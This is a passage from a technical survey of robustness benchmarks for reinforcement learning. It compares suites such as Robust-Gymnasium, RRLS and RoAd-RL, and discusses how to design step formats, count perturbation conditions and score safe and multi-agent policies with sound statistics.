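The ranking of methods depends on whether they are scored on average or worst-case performance. Domain randomisation had the best average score for all five robots. M2TD3 had the best worst-case score for every robot except HalfCheetah, where the two methods were too close to separate. RARL beat TD3 in the worst case but lost to it on average, so a robot trained with RARL would be a poor choice for a site with mostly ordinary floors.

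NR-MDP did worse than plain TD3 in the worst case on every robot. It was trained to withstand disturbed actions but tested here on unfamiliar masses and friction. Zubia and colleagues got better results with a similar idea, as most of their guides coped better with changed physics after training with disturbed actions. Whether this kind of training helps with changed physics therefore seems to depend on the method and the strength of the disturbance. When Zouitine and colleagues ran NR-MDP against its own adversary, the walker earned about 5,200, compared with 3,450 for RARL against RARL's adversary. They warn against ranking the two on these figures, because the adversaries had different powers.

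Even ten seeds were too few for some tasks. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, M2TD3's worst-case score was 1.0 with a spread of 3.3, and TD3's was 0 with a spread of 2.3. Three seeds would provide very little evidence on a robot of that kind.

RRLS does not include sensor noise, safety costs or multi-agent tasks, but it has a fixed list of test conditions and a stated rule for computing a worst case from the results. Robust-Gymnasium's experiments lack both.

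### RoAd-RL: defences that did more harm than the attacks

A third suite, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026), lets users combine any attack on observations with any defence that cleans them up before they reach the policy. It supports only single agents so far, though multi-agent support is planned. The paper compares it with earlier tools but not with Robust-Gymnasium or RRLS, which suggests that these suites have developed separately.

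Mohan and colleagues trained agents in two simple environments, a lunar lander and a car on a motorway, using three algorithms in each. They tested these six combinations with four attack settings (three attacks and none) and eight defence settings (seven defences and none), for a total of 192 configurations. The published table covers 126 of them, leaving out one of the defences and all runs without an attack.

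The score is the return over budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the return without attack or defence. A score of 1 means no loss. A negative score means the return fell below zero, which for the lander usually means a crash. The table shows five of the 18 pairs of agent and attack. FGSM changes the observation in one step along the gradient, and PGD takes ten smaller steps. SAC and PPO are the algorithms in Gu and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, and DQN is deep Q-learning.

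| Agent | Attack | No defence | Moving average | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN | FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC | PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| Car, DQN | PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Car, PPO | PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Car, SAC | PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The detector replaces readings it flags as suspicious with the last one it accepted. On the lander, this was far worse than the attack. The detector has learned what recent readings were like, so it probably flags the readings from a fast fall towards the ground, and the policy then steers by an old position.

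Mohan and colleagues recommend defending the policy with a moving average, which feeds it the mean of the last three observations, and say this consistently performs well. It did help on the lander, most where the attack was strongest. But it cut the SAC car's return by almost half, even though the attack alone had not reduced that return.

Two rows need careful interpretation. The PPO car scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and every defence, including the defences that severely degraded the other agents. A policy that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce the same scores, just as the blind StarCraft teams would pass any test of noisy observations. The lander's PPO agent scored above 1 under most attacks. Mohan and colleagues reject this as evidence of robustness, because the agent had learned so little that a bit of noise could improve it.

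The attack budgets also differ. For agents that choose from a list of actions, such as DQN, the attacker may change each observation value by up to ε. For agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, ε limits the total length of the change. The lander has eight readings, so the first rule allows a change up to √8 ≈ 2.8 times as long. SAC lost more than DQN under PGD despite its attacker's smaller budget, so the scores understate how much more fragile it was.

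RoAd-RL can also report the average of the worst episodes and the rate of safety violations, but the published results use only the return-based score. The three seeds varied only the tests, and each algorithm had one trained agent per environment, so the results describe six particular networks.

| | Robust-Gymnasium | RRLS | RoAd-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | over 60 | 6 | 2 environments |
| Mainly disturbs | observations, actions, rewards, some dynamics | dynamics and outside forces | observations |
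| Safe tasks | 9 | none | none |
| Multi-agent tasks | 12 | none | none |
| Seeds in experiments | 3 to 5 | 10 | 3, on one trained agent each |
| Main score | return during training | worst and average return over a grid | return over a range of budgets |

*OmniPiano* (November 2026) extends the idea of a single suite to piano playing, with standard, robust, safe and multi-agent versions of a task for a pair of robotic hands. A user can disturb the observed positions of the hands and keys while leaving the instructions about which finger to use intact, and can change gravity, the friction between fingertip and key, and where each hand starts. The user can also combine these disturbances, giving each its own size and frequency. The list of signals that can be disturbed includes observations, actions and rewards, but again omits the cost.

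## What a single suite has to measure and report

No suite described so far can run the same robustness tests on a single robot, a robot with a cost limit, and a team in which each agent has its own cost limits. Robust-Gymnasium comes closest, but it has no tasks for teams with cost limits. A suite that covered all three would depend on the function that advances the simulation, because a training program receives only the signals that this function returns.

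### What one step has to return

| Format | What `step` returns | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium | five values | one number | no field of its own |
| Safety-Gymnasium | six values | one number | one number |
| PettingZoo, Parallel form | five dictionaries | one number per agent | no field of its own |

According to Gymnasium's *Env* page, any further signals go into `info`, a dictionary of diagnostic information. In PettingZoo's *Parallel API*, agents can join or leave during an episode.

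None of these formats has a field for several costs per agent. The formal model of Ji and colleagues does allow this, since every agent has its own set of costs, each with its own limit. A warehouse robot might have one limit for speeding and another for collisions. A format for all the settings could return six dictionaries:

```
observations, rewards, costs, terminations, truncations, infos = env.step(actions)
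costs["robot_1"]    # {"speeding": 1.0, "collision": 0.0}
```

A single robot would be treated as a team of one, and a task without constraints would return no costs. But training code written for the five values that Gymnasium's step function returns would need changes.

Developers often convert between formats instead, which can lose information. Safety-Gymnasium has a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, that moves the cost into `info` so that ordinary Gymnasium tools work with safe tasks. Another wrapper moves it back. But the tools in between may not treat that entry as a cost. For example, a tool might repeat each action for four steps, add up the four rewards and pass on only the last `info`. A robot that speeds on all four steps then has a cost of 4 but a recorded cost of 1, so a policy that seems to meet a limit of 25 may have a true cost of 100.

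Other conversions merge signals. The *reward cost split* page of PowerZoo, a library of power-grid tasks, describes a six-value and a five-value format. The five-value format puts a single selected number in `info` as the cost, so an algorithm that reads only that number cannot enforce separate limits. When Ray, a library for large-scale training, treats several agents as one group, it adds up their rewards and moves the individual rewards to `info`.

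A suite should give the learning algorithm the perturbed signal but log the true value for scoring. If a test adds noise to the cost and the log keeps only the noisy version, the final score will be wrong.

Gymnasium's `reset` function accepts a dictionary of options, which could hold changes to the dynamics, such as the friction for the coming episode. It also accepts a seed, so a tester can run a disturbed and an undisturbed episode from the same starting state and compare them. The noise needs its own random number generator, because drawing it from the environment's generator would also change every later random event in the episode.

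### The adversary's aim

An adversary that lowers reward tests whether a policy stays useful, and one that raises cost tests whether it stays safe. An adversary that raises reward provides a separate test because it can expose hidden violations, like the one in Liu and colleagues' Car-Run task. A claim that a policy is "robust to adversarial observations" therefore means little unless it specifies the adversary's aim.

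The three attacks in RoAd-RL, the library by Mohan and colleagues, maximise the policy's loss on the current observation, which steers the policy away from the action it would have chosen. The library can count safety violations, but none of its attacks is designed to cause them, so a low violation rate under these attacks would be weak evidence of safety.

For a team, the suite must also specify whose cost the adversary is trying to raise, since disturbing one robot can make another exceed its cost limit.

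### Counting the conditions

Suppose a suite perturbs three targets (observations, actions and dynamics), either at random or with an adversary, at three strengths. A standard task then has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 conditions. A safe RL task adds random noise on the cost signal and three versions of each adversary, one for each aim. In a team of four, the tester can perturb any one agent or all of them, so there are five scopes.

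| Task | Random | Adversarial | Conditions | Evaluations with 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 18 | 90 |
| Safe | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 39 | 195 |
| Team of four | 9 × 5 = 45 | 9 × 5 = 45 | 90 | 450 |
| Safe team of four | 12 × 5 = 60 | 27 × 5 = 135 | 195 | 975 |

These numbers are for one task and one algorithm, and they leave out the undisturbed test that every result needs for comparison. They also cover only an adversary that tries to raise the team's total cost. If it could also target any one of the four agents' costs, the safe team would have 375 conditions.

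Running the episodes takes relatively little compute. With 128 test episodes per evaluation, the number Tomilin and colleagues used, 975 evaluations come to 124,800 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is about 125 million steps, a quarter of what Tomilin and colleagues used to train a single policy. RoAd-RL's published benchmark is about the same size, with 115,200 episodes.

If the tester trained one adversary for every adversarial condition and seed, for 20 million steps each as Gleave and colleagues did, the 675 adversaries would need 13.5 billion steps. That is over five times as many as training the five teams for 500 million steps each. Gradient attacks like those of Liu and colleagues need no separate training for each condition, because the tester can train the critics they use once for each team.

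### Which conditions to drop

Noise on the cost signal usually affects a policy only while it is learning. A tester with a finished policy can therefore leave out 15 of the safe team's 195 conditions, unless the policy observes its remaining cost allowance, as in PPOSauté. A tester studying training needs 75 new training runs to cover those 15 conditions.

It may also be impossible to change the dynamics for one agent at a time. Two robots on the same slippery floor share its friction, and agents that control different joints of one robot share its torso. If all the dynamics tests apply to the whole team, the number of conditions falls from 195 to 147. If the four agents are also interchangeable, testing one of them is enough, which leaves 66 conditions. Testing only one is risky because agents with identical networks may still have different roles. For example, a warehouse robot that works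 beside the walkway can do more harm than one at the back.

Testing only the highest strength would cut the count to a third, but it could miss the worst case, because Zhu and colleagues found that an attack can do the most damage at an intermediate strength.

A perfect cost-raising adversary would make the reward-raising one unnecessary, but the one that Liu and colleagues used was not perfect. A perfect adversary would also make random noise unnecessary, but random noise takes the least compute and serves as a check on the adversary. If the noise does more harm than an adversary with the same budget and aim, that adversary is too weak to support any conclusion.

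A tester can also screen the conditions first. Running all 195 with one seed and then the worst 20 with five new seeds takes 295 evaluations instead of 975. The new seeds are necessary because the worst of 195 noisy results usually looks worse than it really is. Screening can still miss failures that affect only some training runs. If a condition breaks one team in five, a one-seed screen has an 80 per cent chance of missing it.

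### Two policies and four scores

The invented results below are for two walkers with a cost limit of 25. Policy A runs fast, while policy B is cautious but slips badly on a smooth floor.

| Condition | A: return / cost | B: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 3,000 / 20 | 2,200 / 8 |
| Noisy speed sensor | 2,800 / 38 | 2,100 / 12 |
| Heavier body | 2,500 / 10 | 2,000 / 9 |
| Slippery floor | 2,400 / 27 | 500 / 15 |

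The better policy depends on the scoring rule:

| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 2,675 | 1,700 | A |
| Average return, counting 0 where the cost is over 25 | 1,375 | 1,700 | B |
| Lowest return | 2,400 | 500 | A |
| Highest cost | 38 | 15 | B |

As with the delivery robot, averaging the cost over the conditions would hide A's violations, because its average of 23.75 is within the limit. A worst-case score for a safe task has to combine the last two rows by comparing the lowest returns of only those policies whose highest cost is within the limit. B ranks first by that rule, although a policy with a return of 500 on a slippery floor may be of little use there.

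Giving a policy a score of 0 when it breaks the limit works only if returns are positive. If a crash gives a negative return, a policy that crashes and breaks the limit would score better than one that only crashes. Ranking every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that stays within it, as Ray and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

Ji and colleagues also summarise algorithms by dividing average reward by average cost, with the reward scaled so that PPO's is 1 and the cost scaled so that the limit is 1. This ratio can favour a policy that breaks the limit. An unsafe policy with a reward of 1.0 and a cost of 1.5 scores 0.67, while a safe policy with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9 scores 0.56. A robot that barely moves can beat both, since a reward of 0.05 and a cost of 0.01 give a score of 5.

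In the multi-agent results, MACPO did better than MAPPO-Lagrangian on return but worse on cost. On the speed-limited HalfCheetah 2x3, MACPO earned 49 per cent of MAPPO's return and MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 35 per cent. But MACPO's cost was 28 per cent over the limit, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's was almost zero.

Worst-case scores also depend on how many conditions the suite has. Suppose a policy's true return is 100 in every condition, and each measurement has a standard error of 5. The lowest of 18 independent measurements will be about 91 on average, and the lowest of 195 about 86. The same policy therefore looks less robust in the larger suite. One remedy is to use half of the test episodes to find the worst condition and the other half to score it.

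### Averages across tasks

A return of 3,000 is good for a walker but impossible in a task where the best policy earns 30, so scores need a common scale before anyone can average them. Ji and colleagues divide by PPO's return, which inflates scores on tasks where PPO did badly. On the Push task with the Point robot, the RCPO algorithm's return was 5.30 times PPO's. PPO probably learned little there, as it did in Lee and colleagues' noisy version of the task.

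The ranking of three algorithms depends on that one score. The table averages Ji and colleagues' published scores over their 20 navigation tasks. RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, unlike CPO, adjust a penalty weight during training.

| Average | RCPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 tasks | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Without Point's Push task | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Middle 10 scores of each algorithm | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

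The order reverses completely when that task is left out. All of these averages also overstate performance, because each algorithm exceeded the cost limit on at least 12 of the 20 tasks.

The last row is a version of the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend it for comparing algorithms over many tasks, and apply it to individual training runs rather than to each task's average. They found it less sensitive to outliers than the mean, and found that it needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. For Procgen, a set of 16 video games, they recommend scaling scores between an estimated minimum and maximum instead of dividing by PPO's score.

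The interquartile mean is a poor choice for cost because it drops the worst failures. Suppose 15 of 20 runs have a cost of 10 and the other five have a cost of 200. The mean is 57.5, well over a limit of 25, but the interquartile mean is 10. The performance profile, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend, suits cost better because it shows the share of runs that score above each possible value. In this example, it would show that 25 per cent of the runs exceeded the limit.

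Robustness scores have the same scaling problem when they divide the return under attack by the return without one. The PPO lander in RoAd-RL reached a training reward of 122.5, compared with 273.4 for the DQN lander. With a defence that clips unusual readings, the PPO lander had a robustness score of −16.6 under one attack, and the DQN lander had −0.45. Some of that difference comes from dividing by a smaller number. Reporting the return with and without the attack next to the ratio lets readers check this.

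### Seeds and intervals

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and then drew smaller samples from these runs to see how much the results would vary. Median scores were still very uncertain with 50 runs. Many published comparisons on this benchmark used three or five. The researchers recommend reporting an interval instead of a single number, which they calculate with a method called the stratified bootstrap:

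1. For each task, draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the overall score from the runs drawn.
3. Repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores.

These intervals were reliable with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. In an ordinary benchmark, each score comes from a separate training run, but in the 18-condition test the same five policies produce all 90 scores. A policy that is fragile under sensor noise may well be fragile under action noise too, so drawing runs separately for each condition would wrongly treat the scores as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. The tester should instead draw whole policies and keep each one's 18 scores together. The same applies to a safe team's 975 evaluations, which come from only five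 trained teams.

The number of seeds limits what a comparison can detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives a worked example where results vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Showing a gain of 0.05 takes about 16 seeds for each method, and a gain of 0.02 takes about 99. These figures fit the usual formula

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

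where σ is the standard deviation, Δ is the true difference and n is the number of seeds per method that gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent level. With five seeds, Δ has to be about 1.8 standard deviations. Tomilin and colleagues' seed study points the same way, since their intervals were still wide at five seeds.

Testing many conditions adds to the problem. With a 95 per cent interval for each of 195 conditions, about ten intervals will miss the true value by chance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of comparisons. With five seeds and the usual t-distribution, this makes each interval more than four times as wide, so few differences would remain statistically significant. It is more practical to choose a few main comparisons before running the tests, and to use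 the other conditions to look for problems that can then be confirmed with new seeds.

Results also depend on which version of the policy the tester scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that some studies reported the best score during training and others reported the final score. On the Atari benchmark, this choice changed the results by more than the actual difference between the algorithms. Testers should choose which version to score before they see any results under perturbation.

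### Results for each agent

A team total can hide a violation by one agent, as with the two robots in the corridor. A team can also break its shared limit when no agent breaks its own. *Multi-Agent CMG*, a tutorial for the safe reinforcement learning library MASA, uses the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to swerve or drive straight. If both drive straight, they crash and each has a cost of 1. That is within each player's limit of 1, but their combined cost of 2 exceeds their shared limit of 1.5.

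A suite therefore has to report each agent's cost, the cost of any group that shares a limit, and how it counts shared events. MASA counts one crash between two players as a cost of 2, and a suite that counted it once would report that the shared limit held. Ji and colleagues' multi-agent results list only one cost per team.

For single-agent perturbations, a table with a row for each disturbed agent and a column for each agent's cost would show which agents are harmed. In the corridor example, disturbing the robot that stops to unload would raise the other robot's cost and leave the unloading robot's cost at zero.

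A suite needs to account separately for agents that drop out. If a drone crashes on step 10 and is removed, as PettingZoo allows, it adds no more cost, so its total may be the lowest in the team. Reporting each agent's cost per step and the step on which it dropped out would show what happened.
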